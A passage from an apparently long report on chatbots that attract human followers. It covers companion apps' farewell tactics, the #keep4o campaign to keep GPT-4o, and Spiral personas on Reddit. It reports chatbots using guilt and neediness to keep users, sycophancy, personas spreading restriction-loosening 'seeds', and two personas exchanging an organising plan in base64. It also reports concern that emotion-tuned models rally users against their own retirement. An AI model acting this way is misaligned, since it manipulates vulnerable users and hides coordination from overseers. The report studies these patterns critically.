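All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than a plain farewell did, but even the most effective, which worked through curiosity, held them for less than two minutes on average. Anger also led people to write more, often to correct or rebuke the chatbot. The researchers found no sign that enjoyment or guilt kept anyone there. They also read 250 of the conversations that continued after the tactic. In about three quarters, the participant repeated that they were leaving. In more than two fifths they were polite about it, and some tried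 to reassure Jessie, so politeness can keep people talking to a program after they have decided to leave.

Keeping someone in a chat for another minute doesn't in itself win their loyalty, and can weaken it. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that these tactics also made people feel manipulated and more likely to abandon the app and speak badly of it. Needy and coercive replies did the most damage. A company that measures success in minutes of use might keep such tactics anyway, but anyone trying to build a loyal following would do better without them.

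The study of farewells is therefore evidence about products designed to retain users, and doesn't show that any model was seeking followers. The replies came after only four exchanges, so they were part of how the apps normally behaved, but the study can't establish what caused them. A company may have instructed its model to cling to users, or training that rewarded longer conversations may have had that effect. In apps that offer many characters, the model may simply have been playing a clingy one. None of these explanations requires the model to have an aim of its own. The apps also asked only for one user's attention, not for any action outside the chat.

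### Benefit, harm and the passage of time

Many users say their attachment to a chatbot does them good, though such attachment is often treated as harmful in itself. The paper on Replika by De Freitas and colleagues cites studies in which users reported less loneliness, greater well-being and fewer suicidal thoughts. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes another study with a favourable result. People who stay with an app are more likely to have liked it, which may bias such findings, but short-term experiments point the same way. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research in which talking with a companion reduced loneliness for a time, especially when users felt heard. People who feel better after a conversation have a good reason to come back, so the benefit can also strengthen the bond.

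In a three-week trial, Guingrich and Graziano (2025), *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat daily with a text companion or to play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Being told to chat with a companion does not seem to be enough to make it a habit for most people.

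In another trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Their general well-being did not change measurably. The difference in loneliness was still present two weeks after the ban ended.

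These participants mostly used ChatGPT for work and information, so the result is weak evidence about companionship. Some said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked the chatbot. The trial complicates the link Fang and colleagues found between heavy use and loneliness. If hours of use were making people lonely, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping, but the benefit did not vary with how much people had used it each day. The trial may also have missed the people most attached to a chatbot, because every participant had agreed to give it up for $40 a week.

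Longer-term evidence is less encouraging, though it comes from surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Users were not randomly assigned a companion, so some may have turned to one because their friendships were already failing. Only 439 of the 1,182 people in the first survey answered the second.

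In the same survey, 108 of the 439 people, about one in four, had stopped using chatbots altogether. The true share may be higher, since people who had lost interest in the app had less reason to answer questions about it. Many users, then, try a companion for a while and drop it, and the people who mourned Replika or Soulmate were among the minority who had become much more attached.

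## The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Unlike Replika, whose users were looking for a companion, GPT-4o was a general assistant. By Wu's count, it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. When OpenAI removed it, some ChatGPT users started a campaign under the hashtag #keep4o, which was still going in October 2026. The case shows what can happen when attachment to a model becomes public, and how much of the resulting action the model itself causes.

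### Removal, return and retirement

The first petition came before the first removal. IT之家's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese news report on the campaign, dates it to April 2025, the month of the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default and cut most users off from GPT-4o. During the launch demonstration OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then took questions on Reddit, where users called GPT-5 "sterile" and "much worse". He soon announced that subscribers to the paid Plus plan could choose GPT-4o again, as Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down* reports. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much people cared about GPT-4o's qualities, but did not say how long the model would remain available.

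The next dispute was about which model was answering. On 2 September OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, whatever model the user had picked. Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model was replying in their emotional conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the system could switch models in the middle of a chat.

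According to the #keep4o community's press release (2026), Altman had promised plenty of notice before any retirement of GPT-4o, and said in a livestream on 29 October that none was planned. OpenAI gave notice on 29 January 2026, 15 days before it retired the model on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that its newer models now had better personalities and more settings for warmth and tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said it had brought the model back in August because some paying users needed time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for the retirement, although several families had by then sued the company, and seven lawsuits in November 2025 alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions.

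The retirement applied to ChatGPT. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through the API, the interface that lets other programs send requests to a model.

The campaign continued, and its demands became more modest. On 28 February about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with signs, several hundred paper cranes and printed messages from users about how the model had helped them. In May the #Keep4o Community (2026) sent OpenAI a case file proposing that subscribers pay extra for an unchanging GPT-4o with a daily usage limit. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked the company to publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that others would need to run it. If OpenAI could not decide yet, the coalition asked it to at least promise not to delete them.

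量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that the most recent proposal came on 7 October from a long-standing supporter who posts as BlueBeba. It asks OpenAI to adopt an archive policy for retired models and release GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence. OpenAI had not responded to the campaign's later demands by then and planned to switch off the oldest API version of GPT-4o on 23 October. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a post on a small technology site, says GPT-4o will leave the API altogether on 14 January 2027.

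### Thousands of campaigners and 0.1% of users

The petition had more than 21,000 signatures three days after the retirement, according to La Opinión's *Adiós a ChatGPT 4o* (2026), and 23,930 by 11 October. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag on X, from 6,270 accounts, between August 2025 and March 2026. That count excludes replies and reposts. The campaign's own estimate is more than a million posts in all.

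These numbers are compatible with OpenAI's 0.1% because ChatGPT has so many users, about 800 million according to the campaign's press release. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of that total, about 800,000 people were still choosing GPT-4o each day. The petition's signatures would then equal about 3% of that number, and the accounts Wu counted would equal less than 1%. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of the people who open ChatGPT on a given day, the number choosing GPT-4o would be lower. TechRadar's *« On l’a perdu »* also notes that 21,000 signatures can look modest beside the millions who log in every day.

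The campaigners have two fair objections to the way OpenAI used its figure. Free users could not select GPT-4o, so including them makes the share smaller than it was among people who could. OpenAI also routed some people who had picked GPT-4o to other models. These objections weaken the inference that almost nobody wanted the model, though they do not show that the figure is wrong.

Far fewer people took part when more effort was involved. Nearly 24,000 signed the main petition, and about thirty stood outside OpenAI's office. Distance explains some of the gap, since few signers can have lived near San Francisco. A separate petition of 2 February, which asked OpenAI to release the weights for research, had only 472 signatures by October, although it was just as easy to sign. Support for keeping GPT-4o in ChatGPT evidently did not extend to every plan for preserving the model.

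### What the campaigners wrote

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X during the first nine days of protest. Two people coded every post by hand. About 27% of the posts showed relational attachment, such as treating the model as a friend or mourning it. One user, who had named the persona Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13% showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, or reliance on GPT-4o as a tool. About 6% showed both, and about two thirds showed neither.

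The 13% seems to cover much more than dependence for work, although it is often read that way. Lai's codebook includes feeling validated and understood under the same heading, and the code for productivity and automation applied to only 3.7% of posts. Attachment was therefore much more prominent than work in those first days.

Lai's sample is also weighted towards a few very active accounts. The ten busiest wrote 28% of the posts, while more than half of all accounts posted only once. Lai did not remove automated accounts, and notes that people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief or anger.

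Wu's sample covers eight months and 38 languages. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o. It labelled 57,419 posts as clear enough to classify and assigned each a single main theme. Collective action, such as spreading the petition or planning ways to keep attention on the cause, was the main theme of 10.91%. More posts were mainly about how OpenAI had treated its users (15.3%) or about personal experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%). Only 2.3% were mainly about switching to something else.

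About 40% of the posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing its removal. Each post could count towards two reasons, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Reason | Share of the 22,879 posts that gave one |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an established relationship | 36.7% |
| The model's manner and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
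| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Users' demands concerned OpenAI's conduct more often than their reasons did. Users made demands in 27,560 posts. In 46% of these, they wanted the company to explain itself or take responsibility, in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o, and in 21% they objected to routing and other interference with how the model behaved. They asked for compensation or another specific remedy in barely 1%.

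Wu is an independent researcher, and the checks on the coding are unfinished. So far, one person and five models have recoded the reasons in a sample of 200 posts. Nobody has yet checked the coding of themes this way, so the figure for collective action could change.

Wu's study may also not be independent of the campaign. The case file of May 2026, published three months before Wu's paper, describes an analysis of exactly 61,846 posts from the same months, so the two almost certainly share a dataset. The counts depend heavily on the coding rules, since the case file reports 4,951 posts that gave a trusted relationship as a reason, and Wu found 8,403. In both analyses, this was the most common reason and made up about the same share of the posts that gave reasons.

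### Attachment and the loss of choice

Many people lose a product they like without starting a movement. Lai argues that GPT-4o's users started one because OpenAI took away their choice. This explanation draws on the psychological theory of reactance, which holds that people who feel someone has taken a freedom from them will try to get it back, often by resisting openly. One campaigner said, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

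To test this, Lai searched the posts for words about lost choice and rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% in posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these. The language of grief and friendship showed no such pattern. This suggests that losing the choice gave people a political demand without deepening their grief.

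The result is weaker than it looks from the percentages. It is a correlation within posts, and the word search found only about a tenth of the posts in which human readers saw a loss of choice. Part of the correlation may also come from overlap between the word lists. Lai gives "removed without consent" as an example of coercive wording and "consent" as an example of rights language.

The campaign claims more for the study than Lai does. In its press release, it says that Lai proved the uprising was "mathematically predictable" and that GPT-4o's removal set off a neurological form of bereavement. Lai measured words in posts and describes the results as associations.

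Even so, some of what looks like devotion to GPT-4o may be anger at a company that changed a paid service. This explanation fits the timing of the posts. In Wu's daily counts, posting rose when OpenAI first removed the model, rose again around later changes and peaked around the final retirement. People had also protested earlier when there was no persona to defend, as when Reddit's users staged blackouts over changes to that site.

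Anger at OpenAI does not fully explain the campaign. Campaigners could use GPT-5, its successors or rival chatbots, yet some kept asking for GPT-4o for eight months after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. They persisted despite ridicule. In November 2025 an OpenAI employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that it did not behave well enough by its makers' standards, and added, "I hope it dies soon." According to the press release, another employee advertised a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach for the day of the retirement. The most committed campaigners were loyal in the sense set out earlier, and they formed a following, though a small one compared with ChatGPT's user base.

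### Were the newer models colder?

If GPT-5 and its successors were worse to talk to, users might have wanted GPT-4o back simply because it was the better product. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested whether empathy had declined. They wrote 14 emotional conversations, including ones about a recent bereavement, a lonely retiree and a 17-year-old who self-harms, and sent the user's messages to three OpenAI models. They ran each conversation five times with each model, which produced 2,100 replies. A language model then scored the replies from 1 to 10.

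| Quality scored | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising that someone was in danger but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In the conversation with the 17-year-old, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis averaged 3.6 in the second and third exchanges, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

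This is some evidence against the claim that OpenAI's models lost their empathy, but it does not test what the campaigners experienced. Keeman and Keeman used GPT-5-mini through the API, whereas ChatGPT's subscribers had moved to GPT-5 and later GPT-5.2. They also told every model to "be warm", which could have hidden differences in their default warmth. The scripted user could not react to replies, and the models had no history with any user. The judge is a commercial product of the first author's company, and nobody has yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians.

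People also missed more than empathy in this sense. In Lai's posts, users complained that GPT-5 was less creative and nuanced, and that it brushed aside their feelings. Within days of the launch, Altman said OpenAI would make GPT-5 warmer, though he also said early technical problems had made it seem "way dumber" than it was.

The routing in September accidentally tested whether users could tell GPT-4o from another model. According to the campaign's case file, some users noticed when another model was answering, even though the screen still displayed GPT-4o's name. They must have been reacting to something other than the label, most likely the replies. But the system was sending them to a model meant for sensitive subjects, so their reaction does not show that the ordinary successors were cold. Also, users who noticed nothing had no reason to post about it.

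Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, so it sometimes produced unusually perceptive replies that people remembered. Their data offer little support for this explanation, because o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's and no comparable campaign formed around o4-mini. They respond that few people used o4-mini for conversation.

A simpler possibility is that GPT-4o was different without being more empathetic. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that, according to an OpenAI developer, chance affects each training run, so the company could not recreate GPT-4o's character if it tried. A successor could then match all of GPT-4o's scores and still seem unfamiliar to someone who had talked with GPT-4o for a year.

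Some campaigners wanted to keep what they found in GPT-4o's writing. In their press release, they ask for "text-only weights", which would leave out the voice and the images. People who thought of the model mainly as a voice would be unlikely to have made that request, although the campaigners may have asked for less in the hope of getting it. Others valued more than text, such as BlueBeba, who praised GPT-4o's live video conversation in October 2026.

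### What part GPT-4o played

Campaigners may well have used GPT-4o to write their posts. Many of them wrote with it every day, and drafting a petition or a letter to Altman is an obvious use for a chatbot. But there is little evidence of whether or how often they did this. Neither Lai nor Wu recorded whether the model had drafted a post or urged anyone to write one. GPT-4o certainly wrote the eulogy about its own retirement, but it did so at OpenAI's request.

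However, the campaign claims in its press release that after the announcement OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to present the move to a newer model as "positive, safe, and beneficial". Nobody outside the campaign has confirmed this. If it is true, people kept protesting while GPT-4o was under instructions to recommend its replacement.

The campaign can be explained without any direction from the model. The number of posts rose and fell with OpenAI's announcements. People wrote the demands, called the vigil and formed the July coalition, and they could have done all of this without a chatbot's help. Much of it happened after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, when only people with API access could still talk to it.

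Like the baker in the earlier example, GPT-4o was the object of the campaign. It probably also wrote some of the texts. It may have encouraged individual users in unpublished private conversations, as some chatbot personas did in the Spiral communities. Nothing suggests that it chose the aim, assigned tasks or set a date. Still, without months of its replies, few people would have cared what happened to it.

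### A model with defenders or a service with customers

Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher who sees users' attachment to GPT-4o as a safety problem in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Training that rewards pleasing replies could have this effect even if the model had no wish to survive.

The events of August 2025 fit this account, since a few days of protest helped to bring GPT-4o back for six months. If OpenAI had withdrawn it because of a dangerous fault, the same protest could have kept a dangerous model in use. The threat to cancel subscriptions in February 2026 did not have the same effect. In its press release, the campaign gave OpenAI until 12 February to meet its demands, and the company retired the model the next day.

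The campaigners rejected the idea that GPT-4o had manipulated or deluded them. They described it as a "cognitive bridge" that helped autistic and other neurodivergent people organise their thoughts and deal with the world. They saw themselves as defending an aid they relied on, and took it as an insult when this was called addiction. Wu found objections to such labels in 13% of the posts that made a demand.

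The campaign supports its case with a survey of 604 users. Three quarters said GPT-4o had improved their relationships with other people. Among those who used it as an accessibility aid, 47% said their therapist viewed this use positively, and none said their therapist viewed it negatively. The case file gives the number of respondents as 645. It also reports that, among people with disabilities or health conditions who had tried another model, 95% said that model could not replace GPT-4o.

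These answers are useful accounts of what users valued, but poor evidence of what the model did for them. The campaign helped run the survey while it was fighting to keep GPT-4o, and people who had given up on the model had little reason to respond. Respondents also judged their own improvement from memory. The campaign uses these answers to compare GPT-4o's benefits to those of antidepressants, but supporting that claim would require a controlled trial.

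Both accounts can be true of the same person. Someone may get real help from a chatbot, grow attached to it as a result, and then be unable to judge fairly whether a replacement would do as well. A blind comparison, in which campaigners used GPT-4o and a successor for several weeks without knowing which was which, would show how much their preference depends on the replies rather than the name. It would not settle how much a user's wish to keep a model should count when its maker has found something wrong with it.

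## Spiral personas and the communities around them

The #keep4o campaigners mostly spoke for themselves, though a model may have drafted some of their posts. In the spring of 2025, other ChatGPT users began to post on behalf of their chatbots. They announced that their chatbots had woken up, and they shared long texts in which the chatbots claimed to be aware and wrote about spirals and recursion (self-reference). If the chatbots' messages led users to do this, then text alone got people to act publicly for a persona.

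### Lopez's search of Reddit

Adele Lopez, an independent AI safety researcher, described these users in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong. She had wanted to know what chatbots were doing with people whose delusions they had fed. She read through hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, on Reddit and a few other sites, working by hand in case an AI tool sabotaged the research. Most of the cases she found did not involve clinical delusion. She named the chatbot characters Spiral personas and the quasi-religious outlook in their texts Spiralism.

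GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but Lopez found almost nothing of this kind before January 2025. She has since traced her earliest case to November 2024, according to *Chatboții AI și-au creat propria religie*, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's account of an article in The Verge. A few cases appeared in the first months of 2025. The number jumped at the start of April, so the sycophantic update of late April came too late to have caused it.

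Lopez mainly suspects an earlier update to GPT-4o, on 27 March. She also suspects the memory feature of 10 April, which users themselves credited. The feature came slightly after the jump, though OpenAI may have been testing it beforehand. SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi*, a Czech report on the same Verge article, notes that the feature reached Europe later. If memory mattered, European cases should have risen later too, so comparing the dates would test this.

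Many of the users took psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness or brain injury, were neurodivergent, or were interested in mysticism or pseudoscience. To Lopez's surprise, sexual or romantic roleplay with a chatbot did not seem to matter. She also found exceptions to every type, including grandmothers and successful software developers. She calls the common traits predictors, but she had no comparison group. To show that cannabis raised the risk, she would need to know how many similar Reddit users smoked it without ever meeting a Spiral persona.

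### From an awakening to a project

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes a typical case month by month, but warns that the timing and order vary. Suppose a user named Ruth follows this course.

Ruth has a Reddit account that she once used to post about gardening. By early April 2025 she has spent many hours talking with ChatGPT, partly about private troubles, and one evening she asks what it believes about itself. It gradually begins to reply as a named character who claims to be aware, and Ruth feels she has awakened it.

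In May she introduces the persona on several forums about AI sentience, with a short preface of her own followed by a long manifesto by the persona. She stops posting about gardening, and soon the chatbot is writing most of her comments, which end with both their names and a row of symbols. Users call such a pair a dyad, and the relationship often becomes romantic at about this point.

In June the persona proposes a project, such as a new forum. Adevărul reports that some chatbots urged users to found a community that would guide others to the Spiral, with the user as its spiritual leader. By July Ruth has stopped writing anything herself. She pastes messages from another user's persona into ChatGPT and posts the replies, so two chatbots converse through two people. One Reddit user joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots." The remark appears in *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up that Lopez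 wrote in March 2026 for CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches the public about AI.

Most real users never reached Ruth's third stage. Lopez at first called the project "a very consistent development", but in the follow-up she estimated that one occurred in about 30% of cases. She still considers that a high rate, because a project takes a lot of work.

The chatbots clearly wrote many of these texts, but it is harder to establish whether they also prompted the projects. Lopez thinks most of these users would not have started such a project on their own, a judgement she presumably based on their earlier posts. The private chats would show who first suggested what, but she found only a few transcripts.

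### Seeds, spores and other projects

A seed is a short prompt meant to call up a Spiral persona in someone else's chatbot. Most seeds evoke the desired kind of character and try to loosen the model's usual restrictions, often in imitation computer code. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, which users considered less receptive than GPT-4o, and they worked about half the time.

That figure describes how a model responds to a prompt. It does not mean that half the people who read a seed tried it, or that half of those who did came to believe anything. Other users also had mixed results, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, another Romanian report on the Verge article.

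A spore is a collection of information that defines one particular persona, so that a user can bring it back in a new chat or move it to another company's model. Users shared guides to making spores, but most kept their own spores for private use. They moved personas from ChatGPT to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, often at the chatbot's suggestion. Users who rebuild a persona elsewhere show some loyalty to the character, since starting afresh would be easier.

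The idea can also come from the user. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a person who asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite the safeguards. The user pasted the message into several conversations and kept revising it, and the chatbot then claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

Users also set up forums, chat servers and websites to spread Spiralism to the public. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* reports that the welcome post of one forum, r/EchoSpiral, invites people for whom the model has stopped behaving like a tool and begun "behaving like a mirror". Other users published manifestos about consciousness and recursion, many of them openly intended to get into the training data of future models. A few tried to sell subscriptions for $3 to $11 a month or books for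 about $20, but whether they succeeded is unknown.

Some personas campaigned for AI rights, including the rights to exist, to refuse and to keep their memories. Lopez is most comfortable with this kind of project because it is mostly open about its purpose and often matches what the user already valued.

The nearest thing to organising is a message that Lopez decoded from an exchange between two personas. They had switched to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, which anyone can reverse. As CivAI quotes it, the message calls for three short posts a day on X, one comment a day on Reddit and two articles a week on Medium. It also creates roles for recruits, whose first task is to try a seed on several systems and report back. The plan has an aim, a division of labour and a timetable, but Lopez gives no evidence that anyone carried it out. She also presumes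 that the users who pasted the messages no longer knew what was in them, in which case the instructions did not organise those users.

### Copying through people

A seed can spread like a chain letter. Someone posts it, a few readers try it, and some of those who get a persona post a seed of their own. The average number of new posts that each post leads to is the product of four numbers:

new posts per post = people reached × share who try the prompt × share of tries that work × share of those users who pass it on

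The figures below are invented, except that the third row borrows Lopez's "about half".

| | Small audience | Larger audience |
|---|---|---|
| People who see one post | 200 | 500 |
| Share who try the prompt | 2% | 2% |
| Share of tries that produce a persona | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those users who post a seed | 25% | 25% |
| **New posts per post** | **0.5** | **1.25** |

With the small audience, 100 posts lead to 50 more, then 25, and the chain dies out after a total of about 100 new posts. With the larger audience, 100 posts lead to 125, then about 156, and the tenth round alone brings more than 900. The chain grows when each post leads to more than one new post on average, which with these shares happens once a post reaches more than 400 people. Even a seed that worked every time would die out if hardly anyone saw it or passed it on.

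The real audiences seem to have been small. Lopez found that many of the accounts got little or no response, and Adevărul reports that some seemed to be writing for a single human reader. The product was therefore probably below one for most accounts.

Cases can also multiply without any copying, just as a restaurant's bad oysters can make a hundred people ill in one weekend without any of them infecting another. An update to GPT-4o could have worked this way, since it changed how the model replied to a very large number of people at once. Most of the cases Lopez studied seem to have arisen without a seed. The jump within days of an update also fits this explanation.

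Cases can arise spontaneously and spread by copying at the same time. If 1,000 cases a month arose spontaneously and every case, copied or not, led to half a further case on average, the total would settle at 2,000 a month. Half would come from copying, but all of them would fade away if the model stopped producing spontaneous cases. The few transcripts Lopez found often begin with a seed, so copying happened. But people who publish their transcripts may also be the keenest to share prompts, so these transcripts may overstate how common copying was.

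### Douglas on what replicates

Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas asks what the parasite would be if the comparison were taken literally. He thinks it is a replicating pattern of information that can live in models and in people and, like a virus, cannot act on its own. He sees the persona as only a symptom, although it is the obvious candidate because it seems to promote more personas like itself.

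This separates what a persona appears to want from what helps the text spread. A chain letter about a sick child spreads because its senders are kind, but it can still waste thousands of people's time. Similarly, a persona could be gentle and sincere while the pattern behind it does harm, so its friendly tone is little reassurance.

Douglas then applies a principle from biology: a parasite that needs an active host spreads less if it harms that host too badly. A persona in a long private relationship depends on a user who keeps coming back, so this route should favour milder forms. If the pattern spreads through public posts, the user only has to stay well enough to post, and a visible breakdown may even attract attention. Text aimed at training data needs the user only until someone uploads it. If models pass the pattern directly to each other, users' health no longer affects its spread.

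He makes four predictions:

- Variants should become distinct as each specialises in one way of spreading.
- Features that help with copying, such as a wish for continuity and advocacy of AI rights, should last, while spirals and alchemical symbols should change more easily.
- If companies train their models against the pattern, subtler versions should appear within months.
- Harm should divide into very mild and severe cases, with fewer in between. He is least sure of this one.

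Douglas proposed checking the first prediction in late 2026. He wrote that it would count against strong selection if the phenomenon still looked uniform then, and that personas mixing several routes would count against the whole comparison. The evidence so far is thin but mostly unfavourable to him. Lopez's early cases often combined several kinds of project, and TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (August 2026) still described similar language and themes across unrelated accounts and models. Douglas did allow that variants would take longer to separate if few people were involved, but he conceded that the comparison would then be of little use for prediction.

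On the second prediction, there is some evidence that the imagery itself helps with copying. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), researchers evolved messages that spread from one model to another. Many of the successful ones, especially those with an ideology, dwelt on resonance, persistence and an inevitable unity. Spiral texts share much of this vocabulary. However, the researchers picked out these themes by hand, and the models' training data may have included Spiral texts. Douglas himself thought spirals might be partly functional.

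The route through training data is plausible but unproven. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how academics invented an eye condition in 2024 and posted two obviously bogus papers about it, after which chatbots told users it was a real disorder. A manifesto could enter a model's training data in the same way. But a model can produce Spiralism-like replies without being trained on one. Lopez also drew such replies from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ends in August 2024, before her earliest case.

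One reader of Douglas's essay proposed a simpler explanation that doesn't require a replicator. Vaguely spiritual prose is common in training data, and some users respond to it with enthusiasm, so a model trained on users' approval will learn to produce it whenever a conversation leans that way. This explanation fits what OpenAI suspected about its thumbs-up signal.

### Did the users steer the model?

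The psychiatrist Joe Pierre puts more weight on what users bring to the conversation. According to Dagens PS's *Spiralism*, he sees Spiralism as a modern ELIZA effect, in which a person and a model together steer a conversation increasingly far from reality. He doubts that it should be called a religion or a cult. Lopez herself found some support for his emphasis on users in a few personas that were hostile to Spiralism and seemed only to be mirroring their users.

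User steering does not easily explain why people with different interests ended up with the same images. Some users were upset to find others posting insights they had reached in their own chats and suspected theft, but the users had probably not copied each other. Anthropic also found that when Claude Opus 4 conversed with itself, the exchange tended to drift towards mysticism, even though nobody interested in the subject was steering it. One such message consisted largely of spiral symbols.

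Lopez later asked several versions of GPT-4o from 2024 and 2025 the same question ten times each. Știrile ProTV reports that mentions of spirals rose about tenfold from the earliest version to the latest. One question is a narrow test, but the result suggests that the tendency was in the model and grew over time.

Users could still have brought it out. TechRepublic cites research by Anthropic in which emotional disclosures and questions about a model's own nature moved several models away from their usual assistant persona much more than conversations about code or writing did. Ruth did both in one evening, telling the chatbot about her private troubles and then asking about its beliefs.

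### Role play or sincere concern?

Some of the users may have been playing a game or writing fiction together. Lopez considered this possibility for the documents in which personas plan a successor to civilisation. She found the documents silly, but their tone was serious.

At least some users were sincere. CivAI quotes a post headed "I Apologize For All My Posts", whose writer says the chatbot had been inducing psychosis. Another user spent six months believing that a chatbot might be conscious. Then Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged the claims, and ChatGPT backed down and replied, "We were trying to please you." Lopez warns that this confession was probably sycophantic too, so it is weak evidence of why the model behaved as it did.

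Sincere users may have been trying to help. A commenter on Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* argued that anyone who believed a thinking being was trapped and in distress would naturally speak up for it. If so, these users were acting out of misguided altruism, which the word "parasite" obscures. The commenter compared Lopez's account to a description of Christianity that covers the buildings and recitations but leaves out what Christians believe.

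Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity played a large part. She added that the chatbots had also created and reinforced an inflated sense of importance in their users, who felt special for being early witnesses to a new era. She thought the relationship could be parasitic even when the user was willing.

How the users came to believe that the persona was conscious matters more to the question of followers. If the chatbot's messages convinced them, then the text moved them to act through their altruism. If they already half believed it, the model only found people who were ready to help, much as the persuasive models in the petition trials got most of their extra signatures from people who already agreed. The interest in mysticism that Lopez noticed points to the second explanation for some users, but she also found people who had previously sneered at AI enthusiasts.

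### How many took part, and what became of them

All of this evidence comes from cases that someone noticed. Lopez looked for accounts that posted about awakened chatbots, so she could not see people who had the same conversation and moved on without posting. Her post describes the pattern only in general terms, so a second reader would have to guess which borderline accounts to include. She did not imagine the pattern, though, since Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, had noticed it independently.

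Nobody has counted the participants. Lopez estimates that there were roughly 10,000 cases on five platforms, including Reddit and Discord, at one point in 2025. TechRepublic calls this number uncertain, and Dagens PS reports it as a number of accounts. One person can run several accounts and talk with several personas, so the numbers of cases, accounts and people may differ. Lopez's figure of 30% for projects also comes without the number of cases it is based on.

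If each of the 10,000 cases were a different person, they would be about one in 80,000 of the 800 million ChatGPT users that the #keep4o campaign cites. Many more people could have had such conversations, since most chats are private, so the figure is a better guide to how many acted on them in public.

The communities shrank as GPT-4o became harder to access. Lopez saw activity decline in August 2025, when OpenAI first removed the model, and users began writing about their old interests again. By March 2026, about half of the accounts she tracked had stopped posting about the Spiral. TechRepublic, relaying The Verge, reports that posts fell sharply after the model's final retirement in February 2026, but that about half of her original accounts were still active and devoted to the subject.

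These two halves may come from the same count. If they come from separate counts, the accounts that survived the first decline mostly survived the second too, and posts fell because people wrote less often or because the drop was in accounts Lopez was not tracking.

The decline supports the idea that GPT-4o was the main source of new cases. It does not show that the pattern needs GPT-4o, because newer models can still produce it under some conditions and users had already moved personas elsewhere. Some users kept posting about the Spiral after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which is the best evidence of loyalty here.

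## Chatbots as public figures: Truth Terminal and the Synthetic Party

Thousands of people posted on behalf of Spiral personas, mostly to small audiences. By contrast, a single chatbot called Truth Terminal had a large audience within months of its first post on X in June 2024. By then it also had $50,000 from a famous investor and a cryptocurrency named after one of its jokes. People could make money by spreading its message, so its audience may have contained many speculators and few loyal followers. Denmark's Synthetic Party, which presented a chatbot as its leader in 2022, is a useful comparison because its supporters had nothing to gain financially.

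### A bot made from strange conversations

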